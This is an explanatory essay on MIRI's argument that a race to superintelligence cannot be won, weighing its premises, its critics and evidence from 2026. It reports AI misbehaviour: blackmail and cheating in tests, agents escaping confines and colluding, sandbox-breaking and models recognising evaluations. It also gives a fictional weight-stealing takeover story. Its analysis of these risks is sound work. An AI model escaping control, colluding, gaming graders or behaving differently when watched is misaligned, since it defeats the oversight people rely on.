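# The argument by Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI that no one can win a race to superintelligence

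## Who makes the argument and what exactly they claim

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, and Nate Soares is its president. In September 2025 the two published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that became a New York Times bestseller. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, made a video about the book, also called *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*. The title is deliberately blunt. Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that "someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening."

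AI companies are competing to build the most capable systems, and some people in the United States want the government to join the race and beat China. Yudkowsky and Soares think no one can win, because whoever finished first would lose control of the system and everyone would die, including the builder.

Two other MIRI documents from 2025 set out the same position. *The Problem*, published on MIRI's website in February 2025, is the institute's own short statement of the case, which MIRI describes as written independently of the book. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) is a research agenda from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which studies how governments could restrict AI.

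### The terms

A superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, is an AI that substantially surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks, among which MIRI includes economic, scientific and military ones. Stockfish, a chess program that no human can beat, does not qualify because it can only play chess. Older MIRI documents mostly use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI with roughly the breadth of a human mind.

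Alignment means giving an AI system the goals its developers intend, and ensuring those goals are compatible with human survival. MIRI describes a system's behavior as goal-oriented if the system persistently changes the world to bring about a particular long-term outcome. The chess program Stockfish does this on a chessboard without wanting anything in the human sense.

Loss of control means AI disempowering humanity in pursuit of goals that people did not choose. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder overpower all rivals. Much of the disagreement is about who would hold that advantage. People who favour racing hope that their own country will hold it over other countries, while *The Problem* says that the superintelligence would hold it over humanity.

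MIRI proposes halting frontier AI development through a global, enforced moratorium that might last decades. It uses the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means to carry out such a halt on demand.

### The thesis and its conditions

The book's central claim, which Lawfare quotes in full, is that if any company or group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and based on "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI", everyone on Earth will die. Yudkowsky and Soares mean "everyone" literally.

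The first condition concerns how developers make AI. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that they start with billions of random numbers, which an automated process adjusts repeatedly until the outputs are good. They do not write out the mechanisms that produce intelligent answers. The second condition concerns what developers know about the result. Yudkowsky and Soares say developers know very little, because nobody can look at the numbers and work out what the system will pursue. The claim does not cover a developer with a truly different method or a far deeper understanding.

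"Anything remotely like" doesn't specify how different the methods must be or how much deeper the understanding, so a company could always argue that the condition doesn't cover its newest training method. MIRI proposes a rough test: nobody should build superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it will not destroy us, which leaves the judgement to the field rather than to the company with a product to launch.

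The thesis is narrower than the title suggests, since it is not about today's models. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, his 2023 article in TIME, Yudkowsky wrote that the key issue was what happens once AI is smarter than humans, not when it is merely competitive with them. The book makes this distinction less clearly. According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in the book's fictional takeover story that even an AI about as clever as a "moderately genius human" would beat us, because it could copy itself at once, think faster and never rest. So the danger may begin somewhat below superintelligence as defined above.

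The thesis also includes no date for superintelligence, so someone could accept it whether they expect superintelligence in 2027 or in 2070. MIRI's views on timing are separate. Its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024) reports that most of its researchers answered a poll in autumn 2023, and that their median estimate for the arrival of AGI was nine years away, while one of them estimated 52 years.

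Yudkowsky and Soares also do not think alignment is impossible. MIRI expects that there are ways in principle to build AI without the defects it describes, though finding them could take several generations of researchers. MIRI even wants superintelligence eventually, and wrote in the strategy update that never developing it would be "an enormous tragedy". Yudkowsky and Soares think people at their present level of ability should not attempt to solve alignment at all. They would rather enhance human intelligence first and leave the problem to the smarter people who result.

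The AI need not hate anyone. AI Frontiers compares the situation to that of orangutans, whose forests people clear because they want the land, even though they mostly wish orangutans well. The authors are confident about the outcome, which they call an "easy call", but not about how it would happen, the details of which they call "hard calls". Similarly, one can be sure that the chess program Stockfish will beat a human player without being able to predict its moves.

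### What winning would mean

Barnett and Scher describe racing as the rapid development of powerful AI by states and companies for "perceived geopolitical, security, or commercial interests". For a company, then, winning means dominating the market, while for a government it means gaining military superiority and the power to set the rules for everyone else.

They call the most ambitious version a US National Project. The government tightens security at American AI companies and restricts exports to keep powerful AI away from China and terrorists, then takes a leading role in developing AI. The project uses AI to automate AI research, with each generation of systems speeding up work on the next until the process produces superintelligence. If the superintelligence is aligned with its developers' intentions ("miraculously", in Barnett and Scher's word), the United States uses it to gain a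 decisive strategic advantage. The United States can then shut down rival AI projects and perhaps force other nations into an international order that it leads.

Barnett and Scher base this scenario on writing by Leopold Aschenbrenner and by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. They reject the plan as reckless and admit that they may have misrepresented other people's positions when filling in vague proposals. But any version of the plan requires the superintelligence to do what its owners want, which is the assumption the book disputes. Market dominance depends on this as much as world leadership does. "If you build smarter-than-human AI, you don't thereby 'have' an ASI," MIRI writes; "the ASI has you." Yudkowsky had already called such AI a technology with "no true owner" in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*.

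The argument allows that a company or country can win a smaller contest for money and power on the way to superintelligence. Barnett and Scher list fast economic benefit among the advantages of leaving AI companies alone, and they expect AI to matter militarily well before anyone builds a superintelligence. But in MIRI's view, nobody knows where that smaller contest ends. Yudkowsky warned in TIME that a laboratory might cross a critical threshold without noticing.

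The book's thesis applies just as much to a developer with no rivals, so it differs from the more familiar complaint that racing is risky. If haste were the whole problem, a developer with a comfortable lead could slow down and finish safely. Racing does make things worse, though, and Barnett and Scher give the usual reasons, which are that people in a hurry take less care, do less alignment research and miss signs of danger.

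The argument is also not about war. A race could lead to war between the great powers, but Barnett and Scher count that as a separate risk, defined as conflict over AI that causes catastrophic harm. They rate the risk of war as high and the risk of loss of control as medium in a future where countries hold each other back by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, and the reverse where governments mostly leave companies alone. They rate both risks as high for a US National Project. The book's argument would therefore still apply if a treaty kept the peace between the US and China but let both keep building toward superintelligence.

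### A strong claim and a weaker one

The book presents extinction as virtually certain once the conditions hold. MIRI says that without an aggressive near-term policy response, its research leadership would put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%".

That figure is a stronger claim than it looks, because it covers two uncertain steps. Call *p* the chance that, without such a response, someone builds a superintelligence, and *q* the chance that it then kills everyone. If superintelligence is what causes the extinction, the leadership is claiming that *p* × *q* is more than 0.9. Neither number can exceed 1, so *q* must also be more than 0.9. If *p* were 0.95, *q* would have to be about 0.95 or higher.

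Many people who are alarmed about AI would not go that far. A sympathetic *Book Review* on the forum LessWrong accepts the thesis, except that it adds "probably" before "dies".

The weaker claim is that the risk is too high to accept, whatever the exact figure. Barnett and Scher base their case for a halt on this claim, and say that their agenda reflects the views of their team "rather than MIRI overall". They call loss of control the default outcome of building superintelligence soon, but they also say it is unclear exactly how hard alignment is, and they refer readers elsewhere for a full argument about the odds. They hold that humanity should not build systems that could cause extinction until it has justified confidence that things will go well.

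A person can support a halt with a much lower estimate of the risk than MIRI's. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, suggesting a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years (he has also said the risk is above 50%). Someone who believed the 10% figure could reject the claim in the book's title and still want a halt, because few people would let any other industry take a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone.

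The weaker claim, however, does not show that nobody can win. At a 10% risk, someone would usually survive the race and might well win it. A government that feared its rival enough could decide to take that risk, especially if it thought the rival would take it anyway. Only something close to the strong claim removes the selfish reason to race. Under the weaker claim, the case against racing has to rest on the interests of everybody else whose lives are at stake, or on an agreement that binds all the racers at once.

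### How MIRI changed its mind

Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. He came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to what it then called the "Friendly AI problem", now called alignment. MIRI recounts this history in the strategy update.

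For years afterwards, people at MIRI hoped that a careful project would build superintelligence first. MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) quotes a mission statement whose last item was to "implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals", if necessary. The wording was a compromise between Yudkowsky, who usually spoke of MIRI or something equivalent to it building the system, and the director at the time, who was less sure that MIRI should try and hoped it would not have to. "It doesn't, necessarily, have to be in MIRI's basement," Yudkowsky said in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), but he thought it had to be a project that had taken the danger seriously from the ground up. He had never had much hope of handing safety results to some random project at the last minute.

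By 2017 the hope was more modest and much more detailed. In the strategic background to its fundraiser, MIRI (2017) described the most likely way for things to go well. A project with good security, trustworthy leadership and a strong commitment to alignment would gain a technological lead big enough to let it spend a long time on safety. It would understand its system in detail and give it only the abilities needed for a small set of engineering tasks. Those tasks would be enough to end the period of acute danger and give humanity time to think. MIRI added that no existing project met these conditions.

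In this scenario, someone could win the race, but with a limited AGI rather than an unrestricted superintelligence. The scenario was more a forecast than a plan. A follow-up post, *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, explains that the list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, and that MIRI was not itself trying to develop AGI.

People who were around at the time still disagree about how far MIRI intended to build a superintelligence itself. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai, who had opposed the idea since 2004, argues that the plan of about 2013 was a bad one even given what people knew then. He writes that a small team could never have been confident enough to launch, and that most people would not have trusted it with the world-altering power that success would have given it. He also thinks the plan encouraged others,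 including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race. In reply, one commenter who had spent years around MIRI's researchers remembers a strategy centred on solving alignment, building up a research field and improving decision-makers' judgement. Another doubts that MIRI's own building plans did much to speed anyone up, since DeepMind took a very different technical direction. MIRI's mission statement formally kept open the option of building a superintelligence, which settles part of the dispute.

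In December 2020 Soares wrote that the technical research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and a period of regrouping followed. After ChatGPT came out, the public was readier to listen than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article was TIME's most visited page for a week, and the majority leader opened a US Senate forum on AI by asking those present for their probability of doom. According to Barnett and Scher, MIRI began to change its strategy in mid-2023 and announced the change in early 2024. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) attributes the change to less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and relatively more hope that governments would agree to stop. In its *Communications Strategy*, MIRI (2024) said its new objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

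The claim that nobody can win is a judgement about present conditions, not a proof that alignment cannot work. The people who make it once thought a good enough project might win. They tried for years to solve alignment, made less progress than they needed, and concluded that time was running out. A reader who thinks the field has learned more since, or that MIRI was looking in the wrong places, has a reason to discount that conclusion. MIRI now explicitly rejects its old hope, writing that this is not a case where the "right" people just need to build superintelligence before the "wrong" people do.

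A colleague at MIRI named Lisa disagreed with the new priorities. In a footnote to the strategy update, she argued that research was still MIRI's greater strength, and said she expected influencing decision-makers at the AI companies to achieve more than regulation over the following one to three years. MIRI itself thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but chose it because every other plan it knew of looked worse.

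## Why they think the builder would not control a superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares do not number their premises, but their argument needs five:

1. Training adjusts billions of numbers that no one can read or set by hand, so developers grow an AI and do not design it.
2. The goals that result differ from the ones the developers trained for.
3. Most such goals, pursued by something far more capable than people, leave no room for people.
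4. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.
5. Developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to overpower us, yet the methods must work the first time on a system that could.

All five premises have to hold, so small doubts add up. A reader who gave each premise a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the conclusion 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To get the conclusion above 90%, as MIRI's leadership does, the reader would have to be about 98% sure of each premise. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, objected when a blogger used this kind of calculation. He argued that it doesn't account for the ways several safeguards can fail together, or for other routes to the same disaster. That is a fair warning about false precision, but the argument still can't support near-certainty unless each premise is nearly certain.

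Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would really overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

### Nobody writes the goals in

Training adjusts numbers called weights. A language model is first trained to predict trillions of words of text, then trained on a smaller body of material to become an assistant. Engineers understand this procedure well, but according to the book, they understand the resulting model only about as well as parents understand their child's DNA. Parents know how to make a baby, but they cannot read its character from its genes.

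Few critics dispute this, although interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, has made progress. In *More Was Possible*, her 2025 review for *Asterisk* magazine, Clara Collier instead questions how much the premise adds to the argument. In 2006, Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would build AI by hand, but he still expected it to have alien values because he thought its values would change drastically as it rewrote itself into a superintelligence. Collier argues that if this is still the real reason, today's training methods hardly matter. She adds that training an AI on human writing might even help, because the writing carries human values and ways of thinking.

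Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the danger comes from superintelligence of any design, as Collier acknowledges. But then the first premise implies only that developers cannot check a system's goals by inspecting it, and leaves open whether those goals are bad.

### The comparison with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares think training produces goals because pursuing goals is a good way to succeed. Their example is o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. In a security exercise, o1 had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a server, but by accident the server was not running. o1 found a way to start the server so that it would output the text directly. Nobody had trained o1 for that situation, but it had learned to keep looking for ways to solve the problem.

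Their argument that the goals will be the wrong ones relies on human evolution. Natural selection rewarded leaving descendants, but it did not produce people who care about that above all. Sugar and fat were scarce and full of energy, so ancestors who enjoyed them ate better and had more children, and the enjoyment spread. While people hunted and gathered, eating the foods they enjoyed helped them reproduce. Later, people invented ice cream, and then sucralose, a sweetener that satisfies the taste but provides almost no energy. They also invented birth control. Someone who knew only what natural selection rewards could hardly have predicted any of this.

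Training rewards answers that people rate as helpful, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the system to acquire whatever drives happen to produce such answers. A much more capable system, they argue, would have many more ways to satisfy those drives, and the most effective ones may have nothing to do with helping anyone.

The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, thinks the comparison with evolution is useful as a first lesson in how training works, but not as a guide to how hard alignment is. He argues that developers try to make AI behave well in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas no one was guiding evolution to produce creatures that would pursue reproduction in them. Developers can test a model in a huge variety of situations, including ones designed to provoke bad behaviour. They can also look inside it to some extent, and train it against seeking power,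 which evolution often rewarded.

Evolution can change only the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain, whereas training changes every weight directly. Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work with AI and so has a stake in the matter, therefore thinks training has more in common with how a person learns during life. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest, for example, will very probably condemn it too.

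These objections weaken the comparison, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not depend entirely on it. They use it to show that the link between training and goals is complicated, then argue that some of the complications will be hard to find or fix because they may appear only after a system has thought for a long time, corrected itself, or built its own successors. They write that if every complication showed up early and had an easy solution, only a fool's AI would kill everyone. Defenders of the book add that no test can reproduce the most important change in a system's circumstances, which is gaining a real chance to take over, and that a fake chance is a useful test only if the system believes it is real.

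MacAskill's tools therefore have to detect problems that do not yet show in behaviour. It is not yet known whether they can, and finding out requires empirical evidence that the comparison with evolution cannot provide.

### Can anyone test the claim?

Mechanize also complains that the theory makes no prediction that could fail before superintelligence arrives. In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares list misbehaviour that they think reveals alien drives, such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail in a test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating at coding tasks, and Grok praising Hitler. Mechanize replies that all of this behaviour is rare and thoroughly human. Collier similarly argues that when chatbots flatter their users, the motive is easy to understand, because flattery keeps people using the product.

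Yudkowsky and Soares call good behavior by models weak evidence that the models are friendly, since companies trained them to seem that way. Mechanize compares this to suspecting that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies is trying to poison the office. A poisoning plot could explain the cookies, but so could many other motives, and Mechanize argues that nobody should believe in the plot without specific evidence.

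Mechanize is right that people should not count an AI's bad behaviour as evidence for a theory while dismissing its good behaviour. The cookie comparison is less convincing, since we trust colleagues partly because we know a lot about people in general, and we have no such experience with minds that companies train to make a good impression. AI misbehaviour that looks human is not very reassuring either, because humans with enough power have done terrible things.

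### Why the goals would leave no room for people

The book's third step is that if a superintelligence has goals that nobody chose, "making a future full of flourishing people" is very unlikely to be the most efficient way to achieve them. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider ways people might survive anyway. They argue that the AI would not need our labour, because machines could do any work that people do. It would not gain from trading with us if it could make better use of our land and materials itself. If it enjoyed something about us, it could probably design something that provided the same enjoyment better. Leaving us alone would also be risky, since people might start a nuclear war or build a rival superintelligence.

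The psychologist Steven Pinker has long rejected this kind of story. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argued that intelligence is different from wanting something, so intelligence alone gives a machine no urge to conquer. His *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) criticizes "AI 2027", a forecast by the AI Futures Project. In one of the forecast's endings, a superintelligent AI cures most diseases and ends poverty, then exterminates people because they are in the way of its factories and solar panels.

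Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Pinker that intelligence does not determine goals. They say training supplies the goals, and companies now deliberately build agents that pursue objectives on their own. So Pinker's older argument works against the idea that any clever machine must want power, but their book does not make that claim.

Collier's point about human text is a better objection. A system that absorbed even a little real concern for people might spare them, since keeping them alive would take few of a superintelligence's resources. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system can learn to predict what people say without thinking as they do, and that many different goals could lead it to act kindly in training. This shows that survival is not guaranteed, but to show that it is very unlikely, they need a stronger form of the second premise, in which the system acquires almost none of the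 goals its developers intended.

### Whether it would win

MIRI points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without studying any human games, and within three days it could beat every human player. A superintelligence could also copy itself in minutes and find strategies in areas of science that people have not yet explored. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army.

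They illustrate the point with a story about a fictional AI called Sable, which steals its own weights, runs an unmonitored copy, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus sees several points in the story where Sable could be stopped. Developers could take warning signs seriously and guard the weights better, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI models could watch the more powerful ones for signs of scheming. He also finds it implausible that an AI could be able to prove the Riemann hypothesis while its makers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. By late 2026 government and independent evaluators were testing the leading models, so Kraus was right that the world would respond as AI advanced.

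Kaveh (2026), a physicist, objects in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that the physical world is unlike chess, where players can be sure that a stronger opponent will beat them without knowing how. He argues that building a machine civilisation requires hauling enormous amounts of material across the globe, and that people would notice the preparations for a worldwide attack. He is criticising "AI 2027", in which humanity dies in 2030.

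Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would need fewer experiments than human scientists do. They say it would learn more from existing data, simulate what it could, design its technology with wide safety margins, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could speed up the work a great deal, but doubts that it would make self-replicating microscopic factories easy to build, especially for a system only moderately smarter than people.

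The bottlenecks Kaveh describes are a good reason to doubt that an AI could take over within a few years. They are a weaker reason to doubt that an AI could take over eventually, because it could look harmless while people built the factories and power plants it needed. This premise is hard to deny for a system that surpasses all of humanity at everything, but much easier for the first system that is slightly better than the best humans.

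Kraus also suggests that billions of capable AI agents might stop any one of them from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that if nobody can align any of these agents, the agents could cooperate with each other and leave people out.

### One attempt

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls the gap "between before and after" the central difficulty. The gap separates the time when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals from the time when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before that point, but the ideas have to work after it.

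Yudkowsky and Soares compare controlling a superintelligence to three kinds of engineering. The faults in a space probe often show only after launch, when nobody can reach it. The reaction in a nuclear reactor can grow faster than its operators can respond, and the margin for error is narrow. In computer security, an intelligent attacker looks for the one case the designers missed, and here the attacker could be the AI.

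MacAskill disputes the idea of a single leap. In a passage from his review quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* ("FOOM" is slang for runaway self-improvement), he describes people aligning a system somewhat below human level, which then helps them align a more capable one, and so on. Mechanize makes a related point by comparing AI to Microsoft, which nobody can easily switch off but which cannot take over the world either. It argues that AI will spend time in the same middle range, where people can notice problems and fix them. A commenter under *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* objects that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A change of conditions can break a method, but somebody has to show that this particular change will break it.

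Yudkowsky told Collier that his argument does not depend on fast progress. He and Soares compare building a superintelligence to raising dragons as slaves. It makes little difference whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly, because once grown they can kill their owner. Collier is unconvinced, and thinks that doom is no longer certain without a sudden jump.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* also quotes, accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he rejects the idea that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. This seems correct. However slowly AI improves, there will be a first system that could take over if it tried, so developers will still have only one attempt at that point. Gradual progress does give them practice on earlier systems, which may or may not carry over to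 that one.

MIRI's defenders say they consider present work insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill, commenting on *A Reply to MacAskill on “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, asks how anyone can be so confident even of that, given everything people might still try. He puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%. People who believe in gradual progress can still be worried. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Christiano now thinks a takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

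### Could AI do the alignment research?

MacAskill's ladder depends on AI doing much of the work, which Kraus considers perhaps the most important reason for optimism. This can succeed only if some system is capable enough to make real discoveries about alignment while still being safe to use, and if people can tell good results from bad ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares deny both. An AI able to solve the problem by itself "would itself be too smart, too dangerous", they write. They allow that weaker systems could help with interpretability, but say that seeing a problem this way doesn't fix it. They also claim that people cannot tell which proposed solutions are right.

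The first denial is too quick, because the helper doesn't have to solve the whole problem. Kraus finds it hard to rule out systems that produce useful ideas and reliably refrain from murder, and many such systems might make a lot of progress by working on smaller pieces. Checking their work is a more serious problem. A computer can verify a mathematical proof line by line, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a method will keep a superintelligence under control. Reviewers would have to rely on their own judgement of work they might not fully understand.

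*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) reports an experiment on versions of OpenAI's model o3 from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader favoured one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what the grader favoured. An AI research assistant with that habit would tend to produce alignment work that its reviewers like, which is useful only if the reviewers can recognise good work. The experiment does not show that companies' finished products, which do get safety training, behave the same way.

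MacAskill also expects little time, though more than MIRI does. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress at today's pace will happen in one year. Safety researchers could use the same AI labour, but they would need to keep up with that pace.

### What the models of 2026 did

Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien describe incidents outside the laboratory in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026). By their account, AI agents at OpenAI began to escape their confines in May 2026, reached the internet and broke into other companies' systems in July. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on their tasks and gain resources. OpenAI disclosed the incidents at the end of July, and in August they turned out to be much worse than the company had suggested.

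This is good evidence that training can produce conduct the developers did not want, and that developers may be slow to discover it or tell others. It also counts against Kraus's hope that many AIs would keep each other in check, since these AIs cooperated. But cheating to finish a task is not a very alien purpose, and people survived to study what had gone wrong, as believers in gradual progress had predicted.

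Other results look better for the developers. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes tests of Anthropic's models in a sandbox, a closed environment that the testers had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%. So developers can greatly reduce a specific bad behaviour from one model to the next, and Yudkowsky and Soares should count that as a success for ordinary methods.

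However, the model may know when someone is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a deceptive model suspected a test 96% of the time and behaved well whenever it did, it would misbehave in at most 4% of scenarios. A result of 3.1% could not distinguish that model from an honest one that occasionally slips. The two figures come from different tests, and considering a possibility is not the same as acting on it, so this is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 deceives anyone. But it does make the low figure weaker evidence of how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is watching.

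METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reached a similarly guarded view in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of misalignment. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. But METR based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It was also not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

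A superintelligence would by definition not have those limits, so METR's reassurance does not apply to one. The most direct evidence about premise five would come from a system that could have seized power, knew it, and refrained, but nobody can safely run that experiment. Researchers can still plant a hidden motive in a weaker model and see whether their colleagues find it, or check whether a method that worked on one generation works unchanged on the next. A long run of successes would make Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence hard to defend, though it would still be a guess that the methods would work on a superintelligence.

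## Why they think being first or well-meaning would not help

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if nobody can make a superintelligence do what its operators intend, the operators' intentions have no effect on what it does. In their view, a democracy and a dictatorship using today's methods would get the same result. "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest," they write in *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, a page of their book's online supplement. They are responding to a common view among people who accept that AI is dangerous, which is that the most responsible developer should build it first.

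They consider AI engineers less prepared than the operators of the Chernobyl nuclear reactor, which exploded in 1986. Physicists understood that reactor well, and its operators had careful safety manuals but neglected them. They argue that nobody can write such a manual for a superintelligence.

The argument that it doesn't matter who builds superintelligence, because nobody can control it, works only if the chance of control is close to zero for everyone. If the chance were moderate, the builder's character would matter. Good values still wouldn't pass into the machine by themselves, but they would affect how long the builder tests it and whether the builder stops when something looks wrong. If a careful company had a 40% chance of keeping control and a careless one had 10%, everyone should prefer the careful company, even though both would be reckless to go ahead. So someone who doubts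 Yudkowsky and Soares's premises about alignment has no separate reason to accept their claim that a well-meaning builder wouldn't help.

### One project for the whole world

MIRI (2025) applied the same reasoning to the most favourable case in a blog post published the day before the book came out. In this case, all frontier AI development moves into a single project under tight international controls, and every other project is illegal, so no rival is hurrying the researchers. MIRI concluded, "By far the likeliest outcome of this is that we all die."

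Yudkowsky and Soares explain why in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, another page of the supplement. An international team of alchemists, they say, can't turn lead into gold any more than one alchemist can. They also distrust the people who would run such a project. The managers would have to spend decades refusing thousands of research proposals from scientists promising cures for cancer and untold wealth. At Chernobyl, operators had tried the safety test in 1982, 1984 and 1985 before the attempt that destroyed the reactor. NASA postponed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger three times in quick succession before the flight that killed its crew. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that managers whose AI had failed three safety tests would press "go" the fourth time out of embarrassment, though they say they know less about institutions than about machine intelligence.

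Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* disagrees. It argues that even a short monopoly would let the developer slow down while AI was rapidly improving itself, and that a pause of a few months at that point could be hugely valuable. It also argues that the model's weights would be easier to protect from theft, and that no single country would end up in control of superintelligence.

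The disagreement is about how much researchers could learn in those months. MIRI expects the work to take decades, so a few months would hardly help. But Barnett and Scher of MIRI suggest that a long halt might eventually lead to an international project, modeled on the European particle physics laboratory CERN, to develop AI slowly.

### An illustration with numbers

Whether a country does better by racing or stopping depends on how likely the winner is to keep control of its superintelligence. Suppose two equally matched countries each score extinction at 0, the rival's win at 40, both countries stopping at 60 and their own win at 100. These scores are invented, and other scores would move the thresholds below. Let *p* be the chance that the winner keeps control, and assume that everyone dies if it doesn't.

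If both countries race, each has an even chance of finishing first, so each can expect *p* × (½ × 100 + ½ × 40), or 70*p*. If only one races, it will finish first and can expect 100*p*, while the other can expect 40*p*. If both halt, each can expect 60, whatever *p* is.

| Chance of keeping control (*p*) | Each country's score if both race | Score for breaking a halt alone | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
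| Above 0.86 | Over 60 | Over 86 | Both prefer the race to a halt |
| 0.6 to 0.86 | 42 to 60 | 60 to 86 | Both prefer a halt, but each is tempted to break it |
| Below 0.6 | Under 42 | Under 60 | A halt is stable once each trusts the other to keep it |

Yudkowsky and Soares put *p* close to zero, but a government doesn't have to agree with them to find a halt stable. Under these scores, a 50% chance of losing control is enough to make it stable.

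Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, call a 10% risk of extinction unacceptable and point out that nuclear regulators act on risks hundreds of times less likely. Yet at that level of risk (*p* = 0.9), the two countries slightly prefer the race, by 63 to 60, because extinction scores only somewhat lower than a rival's victory. If a government gave extinction a score of −1,000 because it cared about everyone alive and everyone who might live later, racing would score −37 and the halt would win easily.

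Racing is also worth less when there are more racers. With five equal competitors, each has a one-in-five chance of finishing first, and racing yields only 52*p*. All five would then prefer a halt even if control were certain. The AI companies are closer to this position, although each could still gain by being the only one to cheat on a halt.

If the rival will race whatever happens, racing yields 70*p* and abstaining yields 40*p*. Racing is then better at any *p* above zero, unless the extra haste cuts *p*, the chance of control, by more than about 43%. For example, if a second racer would reduce *p* from 0.5 to 0.25, racing scores 17.5 and abstaining scores 20. With *p* at 0.05, where Yudkowsky and Soares might put it, the scores are 3.5 and 2, and both choices are terrible. The argument therefore supports a joint halt much better than one country stopping alone.

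A joint halt is difficult to maintain if the two governments disagree about *p*. A government that believes *p* is 0.95 expects 95 points from breaking the halt and 60 from keeping it, while one that believes *p* is 0.05 expects only 5 from breaking it. The halt holds only if other countries can reduce the optimistic government's expected payoff from breaking it by more than 35 points.

Yudkowsky and Soares use almost the same numbers in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, where they think people who expect a country to defect are imagining a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They concede that some state might be reckless enough to try at those odds. But they believe the real odds are far worse, and that leaders who understood this would want a ban to protect their own lives. They note that North Korea broke international law to get nuclear weapons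 but has not used them. If a leader remained unconvinced, they argue, the other powers would have to threaten force.

Governments may well disagree this much. Smith (2026) wrote in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that China needs to be "properly scared" too. In November 2026 an article in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that the article did not call for slowing down. His impression is that Chinese AI companies take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence. A company that expects only human-level AI has little reason to fear losing control of something much smarter.

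### What a lead can buy

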